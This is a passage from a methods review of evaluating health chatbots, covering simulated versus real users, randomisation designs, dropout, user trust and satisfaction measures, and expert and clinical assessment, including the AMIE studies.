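Studies outside health suggest why simulated users do so well. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares them with real users on the same tasks, using 1,000 real multi-turn conversations from 16 areas of chatbot use. The simulated users caused less friction, gave much more positive feedback and disclosed more context. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

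Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) groups tasks by how often agents succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. Where agents succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, the rate with people was 39.0%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since tasks picked for an extreme result in one test tend to have less extreme results in the next. Even so, a developer cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

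In medicine, the main concern is how much information simulated patients volunteer. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that patients in an existing simulator, PatientSim, often supplied enough detail for a diagnosis, which real patients frequently fail to do. The researchers made current symptoms vaguer, let some patients offer a self-diagnosis instead of a description, and had others hide missing details in long, irrelevant talk. Clinicians found the revised patients more realistic. Such changes can greatly affect scores. In *VeriSim* (2026), a simulator with adjustable communication problems, diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8% for the medical model Meditron-70B and from 64.2% to 41.8% for the smaller BioMistral-7B when patients communicated less clearly. A model's score therefore depends partly on how unclear the researchers make the patients.

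It is also hard to show that a simulator is realistic. Developers often check that its statements match the written case, but a simulated user can repeat every fact correctly and still be far more forthcoming than a real patient. Clinicians' opinions are only limited evidence of realism. *VERA-MH* (2026), on a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses human actors as the standard because privacy rules make real patient conversations hard to obtain, so it compares simulated users with actors rather than with real patients.

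Basing simulated users on real conversations is better, but not a complete solution. *SIM-UT* (2026) did this for chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that advise people how urgently they need care, and had local teams check the personas. The paper still acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

Simulated people may misrepresent the difference between two agents even when their average answers look right. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for participants in behavioural trials. After training on a pilot sample from the trial, the models reproduced the observed rates to within sampling error, but their estimates of the intervention's effect were no more accurate than forecasts made without any model. The simulated participants did not hold health conversations, so the result may not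 fully apply here, but it is a good reason to check simulated users against people on the difference between two agents as well as on average scores.

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults before anyone is at risk. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested an agent from the company Verily on 772 invented cases. Physicians considered 406 of these urgent, and the agent recommended too low a level of care in 28 of them, or 6.9%, which exceeded the 5% limit set in advance. The company learned that the agent needed work without exposing patients to it. Even if the agent had passed, the company would have needed a study with real users, as Patwardhan says.

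Too few studies involve real users. The review *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* counts seven studies that tested prompts without real users and three that involved them.

### Real symptoms at scale

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered an experimental agent to Fitbit app users in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026. Participants were unpaid and described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the agent, all built on Google's Gemini.

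The base version behaved much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user decide what to mention. Two versions asked the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. One used a fixed list, while the other could skip irrelevant questions. The remaining two versions chose their own questions. One showed a provisional list of possible diagnoses at every turn, and the other showed it only at the end.

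Participants could report a health professional's diagnosis straight away or two weeks later. The researchers counted the agent as accurate if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the base version. Versions that used doctors' questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from asking for more information before settling on an answer.

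These results are not directly comparable with Oxford's, which look far worse, because Breda and colleagues graded the agent's list, while Bean and colleagues graded the participant's own conclusion. The closest Oxford figure is the 65.7% of GPT-4o conversations that mentioned a relevant condition. SymptomAI does not show whether users picked the right condition from the list of five. Some users had also seen a professional before the conversation and may have described their symptoms in a way that pointed towards the diagnosis they had received.

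The study does support one Oxford finding with real patients, that an agent will miss some relevant facts if it waits for users to volunteer them. A simulated user who volunteers everything would hide this weakness and make the base version look as good as the others.

### Which topics the conversations cover

An agent's average score also depends on the mix of topics. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer queries from six public benchmarks by topic, purpose and type of user. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 queries and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

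Single questions made up 91.9% of the queries. Only 4.6% mentioned an older adult and 6.4% a child, although some people who gave no age may also have been older adults. Queries about managing a chronic disease made up 5.5%, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries, only nine of them in the newest benchmarks, which include the conversational one.

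People may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor, so doctor visits are an imperfect comparison. But the Pew survey of chatbot users by Kikuchi and colleagues suggests a similar gap. Understanding lab results was nearly as common a use as working out the cause of symptoms, whereas symptom queries in the benchmarks outnumber those containing lab results by almost five to one.

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every benchmark publish a profile of its queries, much as a clinical trial reports who took part. A new study can also plan its mix of topics in advance. Researchers estimate from logs or surveys what people ask, then set a minimum number of conversations for topics that are rare but dangerous. They report results for each topic separately and, if they want an overall figure, weight the topics by how often people ask about them.

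How urgent and routine cases are weighted can considerably change an agent's overall error rate. In Patwardhan's test, the agent recommended too little care in 28 of 406 urgent cases and 56 of 305 cases that needed a routine appointment, or 11.8% of these cases combined. The designers deliberately included many urgent cases. If only one case in 20 were urgent, the same agent would make this error 17.8% of the time, because it did worse on the routine cases.

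Studies with direct users also leave out or underrepresent some groups. Because of its exclusions, the visit-preparation trial cannot show how the agents handle pregnancy or mental health disorders. In SymptomAI, women made up 68% of participants, so Breda and colleagues also collected symptoms and diagnoses from 1,509 people in a general survey panel. The system was right for 72.6% of them, compared with 77.7% of the app users. The panel members filled in a structured questionnaire, so this comparison tests how well the system diagnoses other groups but not how well it interviews them.

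### Trying every agent

After choosing the conversations, researchers have to decide who uses which agent. They can have each person try every agent, as in the coaching study.

1. The researchers freeze every agent, so that an update cannot change it halfway through.
2. They draw up a set of orders in which each agent comes first, second and so on equally often. With two agents, half the people start with A and half with B. With five agents there are 120 possible orders, but a well-chosen set of ten is enough for each agent to take every position, and to follow every other agent, equally often.
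3. They assign people to the orders at random and give the agents neutral names.
4. Each person rates every agent straight after using it and ranks them all at the end.

When each person tries both agents, they serve as their own comparison, so it matters little if one person gives high marks to everything and another to nothing. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *r*, this design needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as one in which each person tries a single agent to compare the two agents with the same precision. For example, if *r* is 0.5, 100 people who each try both agents give the same precision as 400 who each try one.

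This calculation assumes that the first conversation does not affect the second, which is often untrue in health. If the man with the decongestant tablets first meets an agent that asks about medicines, he will probably mention the tablets to the next agent without being asked. This effect, called *carry-over*, makes the second agent's advice better than it would otherwise have been and shrinks the difference between the two agents. Balancing the order does not remove it, because starting with the worse agent does not help the better one in the same way. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only the first conversations, but with 31 people and five agents that leaves about six people per agent.

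People also change a story when they tell it repeatedly. They learn which details matter, or get bored and leave some out. Instructing them to treat each agent as new, as in the coaching study, helps, but they still remember the previous conversation. Treating the second agent as new is even harder when people bring a real question, because the first agent may have answered it, in which case they are partly pretending to need an answer.

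Fatigue also limits how many agents each person can evaluate. The coaching sessions left an average of 18 minutes for each agent, including the ratings. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed four simulated patients in random order, for 15 minutes apiece. Random order spreads tiredness evenly across the agents, but tired people still rate less carefully.

### One agent per person

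The alternative is to randomise each person to a single agent, as Tan and colleagues and Breda and colleagues did. This avoids carry-over and suits people with a real concern, who need to tell their story only once. But it takes many more participants, and they cannot say which agent they prefer. It is better to randomise people than conversations, so that someone who comes back gets the same agent. Because returning users count more than once in the results, Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only each person's first eligible conversation.

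This design also requires the agent to stay the same throughout, and recruitment can take months. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers stopped changing the chatbot before they enrolled anyone.

### Keeping users and experts blind

Neutral names do not hide differences in speed. The Personal Health Agent was so much slower than the single-agent baseline that anyone who used both would quickly notice. They might assume the slower agent was more advanced, or they might resent the wait. Researchers can delay the faster agent to match the slower one, which makes the comparison of content fairer but hides the faster agent's real advantage. If the gap is large, it is worth running one comparison with equal response times and another at normal speed. People who try only one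 agent cannot compare speeds, but a long wait can still lower their ratings.

Blinding experts is easier, if the researchers remove clues from the text. Breda and colleagues had physicians compare the agent's list of diagnoses with lists that other physicians had made from the same transcript. The researchers deleted the agent's suggestions from the transcript, put all the lists into the same format and shuffled their positions.

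### People who leave

Some people stop a conversation early, often because of the agent. If the coaches in the coaching study had rated only conversations that ended naturally, they would have seen just nine of the least popular agent's 31 conversations, probably its best ones.

The visit-preparation trial allows a rough calculation of how much this can matter. People completed 500 of the 866 conversations, 83 of 141 with the control and 417 of 725 with a structured agent. The physicians' figures for comprehensive preparation, 50.6% with the control and 67.2% with a structured agent, cover only completed conversations. Unfinished conversations did not cover all the goals the person had chosen, so they can reasonably be counted as not comprehensive. The shares then fall to 29.8% and 38.7%, and the structured agents' lead shrinks from 16.6 percentage points to 8.9.

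That calculation is harsh on the agents, because some people may have left after getting the one answer they wanted. Safety is harder to estimate, since an unfinished conversation may have been safe or may have ended because of an alarming reply. The physicians rated 93.7% of the completed structured conversations as safe. If a fifth of the unfinished ones were unsafe, 87.9% of all the structured conversations would be safe. Nobody knows the true share, but the physicians could have estimated it by reading a random sample of the unfinished conversations.

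Filters can have the same effect as dropout. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled in SymptomAI, 13,917 completed a conversation, 1,228 of these had a usable diagnosis, and physicians reviewed 517 cases. An eligible conversation had to contain at least ten words from the user and, as judged by a language model, enough information for a plausible diagnosis. This rule removes conversations in which the agent failed to draw out enough of the user's symptoms, so the base version's real disadvantage may be larger than the reported one. On the other hand, the accuracy figures leave out anyone who found the interviews too long and quit.

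A study can limit the effect of dropout on its results by recording the turn at which each person leaves, asking them one question as they leave, and including unfinished conversations in the expert review. It should also report how many people were lost at each stage for each agent.

### Reporting guidelines

The current guideline for reporting studies of health chatbots is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART Collaborative (2025), *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*). The group developed its 12 main items through a systematic review and several rounds of expert consultation (*CHART guideline provides 12 key reporting items* (2025)). Researchers should report, among other things, the exact model, how they developed their prompts and questions, what they used as the correct answer, and any potentially harmful replies. The exact model matters because a company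 can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

Randomised studies should also follow CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting clinical trials, as Tan and colleagues did. Its flow diagram shows how many participants were lost at each stage. For agents that assess symptoms, Patwardhan points to a newer framework, SCARF, which covers how researchers choose the cases and decide on the correct answers.

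## What end-users can judge

After a conversation, researchers typically ask users whether they are satisfied, felt heard, understood the advice, trust the agent, know what to do next and would use the agent again. The user's answer to each question settles some points, but on others it is only evidence and can be wrong.

| Asked about | The user is the authority on | The user is only a witness to |
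|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | whether the conversation pleased them | whether it was good for their health |
| Feeling heard | whether they felt listened to | whether the agent used what they told it |
| Understanding | whether the advice seemed clear | whether they understood it correctly |
| Trust | how much they trust the agent | whether it deserves that trust |
| Confidence about the next step | how sure they feel | whether it is the right step |
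| Using the agent again | what they intend now | what they will actually do |

The man with the decongestant tablets is the authority on his own satisfaction and confidence, but neither is evidence that his plan was sound.

Users can even be unreliable when they describe their own reading. In the second round of interviews by Sayres and colleagues, participants tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers, but they also reported skimming them.

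Surveys often mix questions about the user's experience with questions about medical quality. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, patients rated the chat from "poor" to "very good" on listening to them, putting them at ease, and assessing their medical condition. Patients are the authority on the first two but have little basis for judging the third. The form sensibly included a "cannot rate" option so that they didn't have to guess.

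### The questionnaires in use

For their coaching study, Srinivas and colleagues took items from three published questionnaires and adapted them to an AI agent.

The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, from 2019, covers a chatbot's personality, introduction, user experience and error handling. One item is "The agent failed to recognize a lot of my inputs". Agreement indicates a problem, so researchers have to reverse its score before averaging the items.

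The Working Alliance Inventory comes from counselling research of the 1980s. A working alliance is the collaborative bond between a client and a counsellor, or here between a user and a coach. A sample item is "The conversation gives me new ways of looking at my problem". All four items in the coaching study concern goals and change, and none covers whether the user liked or trusted the coach, so a high score is only weak evidence of a bond.

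The Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing (2013) is a questionnaire for clients of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people work through mixed feelings about change. One of its items became "The agent helped me feel confident in my ability to change my behavior".

Users can answer most of these items well because the items are about their own goals and feelings. An exception is a usability item on whether the replies were "useful, appropriate, and informative". Users know whether a reply was useful to them, but often not whether it was medically appropriate. Anyone who thinks it was one but not the other also has no good answer, so separate items for usefulness and appropriateness would work better.

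### Direct users and lay readers

A direct user knows things that are not in the transcript, such as what they hoped to find out, what they left unsaid and whether the advice fits their life. They can also report whether they felt heard, became more confident or will come back. A lay reader of the transcript cannot report on any of these, but can judge whether the text is clear to someone without medical training, whether it is polite and whether they would believe it themselves.

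Researchers often ask lay readers the other questions anyway and have them imagine being the patient. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026), 54 people read medical notes alongside an app's simplified versions. They gave the statement "After reading this, I feel more confident about my care" an average rating of 4.19 out of 5. But the notes were invented, so the rating shows at most how confident people think they would feel as the patient.

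One advantage of lay readers is that they can all read the same text. Another is that researchers can show them wrong advice without endangering a patient. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), a study of overprescribing in India, used transcripts instead of live chats for both reasons. One participant remarked that it is hard to weigh up facts while in pain, a difficulty that people reading a transcript, unlike patients, usually don't have.

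### What drives satisfaction

Srinivas and colleagues tested which questionnaire items were associated with overall satisfaction in their 155 conversations. They first removed items that correlated too closely with one another, which left 13 of the 19. They then used a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for some people giving higher marks than others, and found that six of the 13 had a statistically significant association with satisfaction.

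| The agent... | Change in satisfaction per extra point |
|---|---|
| was realistic and engaging | +0.22 |
| handled my feedback well | +0.21 |
| helped me feel confident about behaviour change | +0.16 |
| helped me understand and frame my goals | +0.15 |
| failed to recognise many of my inputs | −0.11 |
| helped me explore the motivation behind my goal | −0.15 |

Each extra point a user gave a conversation for being engaging predicted satisfaction 0.22 points higher on the five-point scale, if their ratings on every other item stayed the same. None of the four goal-setting items in the model had a significant effect.

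The negative result for exploring motivation is a poor reason to stop an agent from asking about it. Some users liked being asked why. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that the agents with Expert instructions tended to ask about motivation, and that one of these was the very unpopular Expert-Interrogative agent. The published model does not account for which agent the person used, so annoyance at that agent's constant questioning could appear as a negative effect of exploring motivation.

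The regression's 13 items do not include the one on whether replies were useful, appropriate and informative, so the regression cannot show whether an engaging manner matters more to users than useful advice.

#### Criteria from caregivers

Usefulness was the strongest predictor of satisfaction in a larger study by Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*. In the study, 191 US caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. The researchers prepared 40 questions and had the model answer each one in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic). Each caregiver rated six answers. The caregivers were lay readers, since they rated single answers to questions they had not asked.

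Huang and colleagues began with more than 20 criteria from earlier evaluation frameworks. They dropped those that require medical expertise or more than one session and merged those that overlapped, which left eight. Before seeing any answers, more than 80% of caregivers gave accuracy and credibility one of the top two importance ratings, and nearly half gave empathy one of the bottom two.

End-users' ratings of actual answers produced a different order. Each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. The figure was 2.15 for thoroughness, 1.81 for accuracy, 1.75 for readability, 1.52 for credibility, 1.48 for empathy and 1.45 for clarity. Comprehensiveness, meaning how many aspects an answer covered, had no significant effect.

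Accuracy had little chance to make a difference in this study because the researchers varied the style of the answers and did not deliberately include wrong ones. "Accuracy" also meant how correct an answer seemed to the reader, and the margins of error for usefulness and accuracy overlap. The results therefore do not show that caregivers care less about accuracy than they claim.

The caregivers' written comments were more informative about what the eight criteria had missed. The most common complaint was that answers were too long (120 of 415 negative comments), followed by a lack of detail (116). These complaints are compatible because "lack of detail" often meant something specific was missing, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or the reason for a recommendation. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a new criterion for how efficiently an answer provides what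 a person needs to make a decision.

Caregivers also disagreed about tone. They found answers too cold in 77 comments and too empathetic in 37, and 18 people rejected any show of empathy from an AI. Asking whether the tone suited the user and the situation would therefore be more informative than asking how warm it was. Context also mattered for disclaimers, which caregivers welcomed in answers about doses or serious symptoms but found patronising in answers about basic facts.

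Some caregivers wanted a short first answer and the chance to ask for more. None of the frameworks the researchers reviewed assesses how well a chatbot supports this, and rating single answers cannot measure it.

#### An agent that asks for context

Sayres and colleagues tested whole conversations in their 130-person comparison of two agents. Participants spent at least three minutes with each agent. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash without special instructions. The researchers had trained the other agent to ask for context. Its first replies contained a specific clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the baseline.

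When participants rated each agent separately, they were more satisfied with the context-seeking agent's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers and understood their goals, and how efficiently it gave them useful information. When they compared the two agents directly, they preferred it on all of these except efficiency, on which they were neutral, so its apparent advantage in efficiency depended on how the researchers asked about it.

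Participants were also neutral about which agent they would choose for a future topic, even though they had found the context-seeking one more helpful. They may have expected to ask a different kind of question next time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the context-seeking agent and 3.29 with the baseline, but length did not differ significantly for other topics. In the earlier interviews, those who preferred the baseline generally felt that their question did not need narrowing down. A study that measures only which agent people would use in future could therefore miss a real improvement in helpfulness.

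### Does trust track accuracy?

Users' trust ratings would be a useful check on an agent's accuracy if users could recognise bad advice. Researchers have tested whether they can by showing people both good and bad answers.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, drawn from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors. The participants did not know who had written each answer.

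Average trust on a five-point scale was 4.26 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. Willingness to follow the advice was 4.00 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for the low-accuracy ones. Neither difference between the two groups of AI answers was significant.

This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because an answer could be labelled "low-accuracy" without being wrong. Three ratings of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough for that label, and "maybe" covered information that is debatable or depends on the situation.

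People distinguished good from bad advice much better in a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, saw 15 short chatbot exchanges about five health problems. For each problem, two replies were accurate and one was inaccurate. On a seven-point scale, trust was about two points lower for the inaccurate replies. Willingness to follow the advice averaged about 5.1 for accurate replies and 3.1 for inaccurate ones.

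The table shows the share of participants who agreed that each reply was accurate.

| Health problem | The two accurate replies | The inaccurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79.1% and 87.0% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 65.2% and 86.1% | 21.7% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80.0% and 69.6% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | 73.0% and 75.7% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 74.8% and 61.7% | 17.4% |

Even so, more than a third of participants accepted a reply that attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when they know a condition is dangerous, as with chest pain. Their figures do not support this, since more people believed the wrong reply about chest pain than the wrong one about heartburn.

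Cautious wording may have made some wrong answers more believable. The inaccurate replies about chest pain and headache were tentative, while the other three were confident, and the heartburn reply bluntly told the user to ignore the problem. The survey cannot separate the effect of tone from that of the health problem, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. In addition, no clinician reviewed Denecke and Gabarron's decisions about which replies were accurate.

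To test wrong advice that is familiar to people, Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, the chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but only one recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines. The other recommended an unnecessary antibiotic for the cold, an injection for the headache and, for the diarrhoea, a medicine unsuitable for toddlers. All three recommendations reflect common practice in India.

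In this test, 54% of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot's advice in at least two of the three cases, which is not significantly different from an even split. The guideline chatbot was favored by 64% of people with a degree but only 28% of those whose education had ended by grade 12. Only two of the 100 participants said they made their choice because antibiotics are unsuitable for viral infections.

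The researchers then added a one-sentence explanation to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. Of 100 new participants, 85% now preferred the guideline chatbot. The overprescribing chatbot gave no such explanation, so the study does not show whether people would resist bad advice that came with an equally persuasive reason.

Trust seems to fall when an error conflicts with what people already believe, but an error that fits their expectations can go unnoticed and even improve other ratings. Some of Raghunath and colleagues' participants described the overprescribing chatbot as more empathetic or understanding, although the two conversations were equivalent apart from the treatment.

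Trust can also change when the advice stays the same. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw messages about the risks of using AI for health information reported average trust of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for people who did not. If only one of two agents carries such a warning, users may trust it less even if its advice is just as good.

### Measures other than opinion

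Researchers can test some of what users report. Lamb asked two or three multiple-choice or true/false questions about each medical note, on facts such as which medicine was new, and marked the responses against an answer key. Participants got 98.1% right, which is a clear ceiling effect. They had also read the original notes, so they may not have needed the app's version. A stronger test would use harder questions and randomly assign each person to read only one version.

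Each conversation needs its own questions, based on what the agent advised. For example, a researcher could ask the man in the invented conversation how and when he will measure his blood pressure. If he says he will do it whenever he feels unwell, rather than every morning and evening, he has misunderstood the advice, even if he found it clear.

Another measure is the action a person chooses. The Oxford trial could mark these choices right or wrong because doctors had written the scenarios. Direct users bring their own problems, which have no preset right answers, but researchers can ask them before and after the conversation what they plan to do, and have a clinician judge whether the plan improved. This measures intentions, which people do not always carry out.

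Scripted cases also let researchers include both correct and incorrect advice and count how often people accept each. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) did this with community health workers in India, who know more about health than most consumers. When the chatbot appeared to come from the health department, they accepted 90.5% of its correct advice and 9.1% of its incorrect advice in clear-cut cases. The 81.4-percentage-point difference measures how well they told the two apart, which a trust rating cannot do. When the chatbot was presented another way, the workers accepted correct and incorrect advice at nearly the same rate.

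A follow-up survey can record what people did and whether they still think the advice was good. By then, the man may have learned from his doctor that the tablets could be keeping him awake, and he might no longer give the conversation five out of five. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) measured this kind of change for chatbot answers about medicine, maths and gardening. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when participants learned an answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned it was right. The trust and satisfaction questions are therefore worth repeating at follow-up.

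The main difficulty is that few people respond, as in the visit-preparation trial, and those who do may not be typical. Breda and colleagues checked for this by testing whether type of illness and demographics such as age and sex predicted which SymptomAI participants would report a diagnosis. Their model scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these characteristics made little difference to who reported one. But this check cannot show whether people who had a bad experience with the agent were less likely to respond.

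## What clinical experts can judge

An expert can give a conversation a single score for medical quality, but that score combines several separate judgements. The agent in the invented conversation, for example, would score well on correctness and badly on completeness.

The table separates seven questions that researchers put to experts, and lists facts an expert might need but cannot find in the transcript.

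| Question | What an expert can check in the transcript | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information correct? | Statements that conflict with medical knowledge | Whether a general statement holds for this person |
| Did the agent miss a warning sign? | Signs the user mentioned and questions the agent should have asked | Signs that nobody brought up |
| Was the advice urgent enough, or too urgent? | Whether it matches the symptoms described | How ill the person really was |
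| Was the advice appropriate? | Whether it follows accepted practice | Other illnesses, medicines, cost and access to care |
| Was it complete? | Important topics the agent left out | What the person already knew or had tried |
| Did it fit the person's history? | Whether the agent asked for the history and used it | The medical record |
| How likely and how serious is harm? | What could happen if the person followed the advice | Whether they followed it, and what happened |

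Correct advice can still be inappropriate. Ibuprofen relieves headaches, but an agent should not suggest it to someone with kidney disease. An expert who does not know about the kidney disease will judge the advice both correct and appropriate.

An agent's advice can be too urgent or not urgent enough. An agent that sends everyone to the emergency department will never miss an emergency, so it would score well on a rubric that covers only missed warning signs.

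Experts have to make a prediction when they rate likely harm. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases developed by 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These are not injury rates, because some people would ignore the advice or check it with a doctor first.

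Some studies have clinical experts score different aspects of an AI's performance separately. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists rated how well ClinicalKey AI, a reference tool for clinicians, understood each query. They then rated its answer for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and potential harm.

Researchers can sometimes supply the missing facts by giving experts the person's medical record, although it would probably not list tablets bought at a pharmacy. They can also interview the person afterwards, and should ask about cold remedies by name.

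### An examination borrowed from medical schools

Many of the scales in these studies come from the *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, which medical schools and licensing bodies use worldwide. A student interviews an actor who plays a patient, and an examiner marks the encounter using a standard rubric. All students get the same case, so examiners can compare them fairly.

Google researchers adapted this examination for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients, suggests possible diagnoses and proposes what to do next. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) had actors play each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. The order was random, and the actors did not know which was which. Actors and specialist physicians then rated the consultations,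 so each conversation received both a patient-side and an expert judgement.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to test whether AMIE could handle images and documents. The study built 105 scenarios around skin photos taken on smartphones, heart tracings, and documents such as blood reports. Twenty-five actors consulted AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat. The actors could upload a photo or document if AMIE or the physician asked for it, so the test covered requesting evidence as well as interpreting it.

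Eighteen specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 7 of 9 measures of handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy.

Those 29 measures are not independent, because a specialist who is impressed by a thorough interview will probably give it higher marks on several of them. Text chat may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they usually see or at least hear their patients.

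*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* partly addresses this problem. Ten primary care physicians and a version of AMIE that can see and speak held consultations with actors playing patients, through a video-call interface, in 100 scenarios. Twenty other primary care physicians rated AMIE as good as or better than the ten physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, planning care and examining the patient. The 15 actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining conditions but preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership. The physicians had their cameras off because AMIE has no face to show, so their advantage in rapport might have been larger in an ordinary video call.

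Using actors also limits which cases a study can include, because they can limp or pretend to be in pain but cannot produce a swollen joint. The video study left out skin conditions, children and anything that required an intimate examination.

A more important limit is that AMIE has a narrower job than consumer agents. It takes a history and works towards a diagnosis and a plan. Of the four kinds of request that Heydari and colleagues found, only questions about symptoms closely match this job. An agent scores higher on an examiner's rubric for taking a full medical history, but someone who asks what a cholesterol result means may not need to give one. Researchers who use these scales for every conversation would penalise an agent for a sensible short answer.

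### From actors to patients

AMIE also interviewed real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

The preprint *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports on patients who had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint, and who clinic staff had already decided did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Of 114 people who started a text chat with AMIE, 100 completed it, and 98 of those went on to their appointment. The study had no comparison group of patients who prepared in another way.

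A physician watched all 100 chats live and could stop a chat if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE caused serious distress or if the patient asked to end it. Nobody had to stop one. This is reassuring, but zero stops is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, and the clinic had already filtered out emergencies.

The supervisors did sometimes step in without stopping the chat. The preprint describes three such occasions, including one when AMIE referred to a patient's past operation as if it were still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats and noted one made-up statement.

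#### What the medical records added

Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists read the patients' medical records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases, in its top three in 73 and in its top seven in 88. Experts could not have measured this accuracy from the transcripts alone.

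Even the records were not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating clinicians received its transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. Its list may have influenced some clinicians, but these illnesses may also have been easier to recognise.

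A panel of internists also compared AMIE's diagnoses and care plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing who had written which. Three internists rated each case. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, which had only the chat, the clinicians had met the patients and knew what their clinic could offer.

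The internists judged the conversations favourably and marked the medication history as inadequate in only one case. They were more positive than the patients on the questions that both groups answered.

The treating clinicians also provided valuable expert judgement because they could check the transcript against the patient they were seeing. They completed 60 surveys. In 16, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. In 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing.

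### Who counts as an expert

Clinical experts differ widely in what they know. Primary care physicians often see people with vague symptoms and no diagnosis, so they are good judges of how urgent a problem is and whether an agent's advice is proportionate. Specialists are more likely to notice a subtle error about a disease in their field, but they may expect tests that would be excessive at a first consultation. Health coaches can judge whether a plan to walk more suits a person's motives and daily life, but not whether two medicines are dangerous together.

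A study that covers symptoms, test results and habits needs raters from more than one profession, and each rater should judge only the content within their expertise. Physicians rather than coaches should therefore have rated the medical content in the Personal Health Agent test.

#### Does experience matter?

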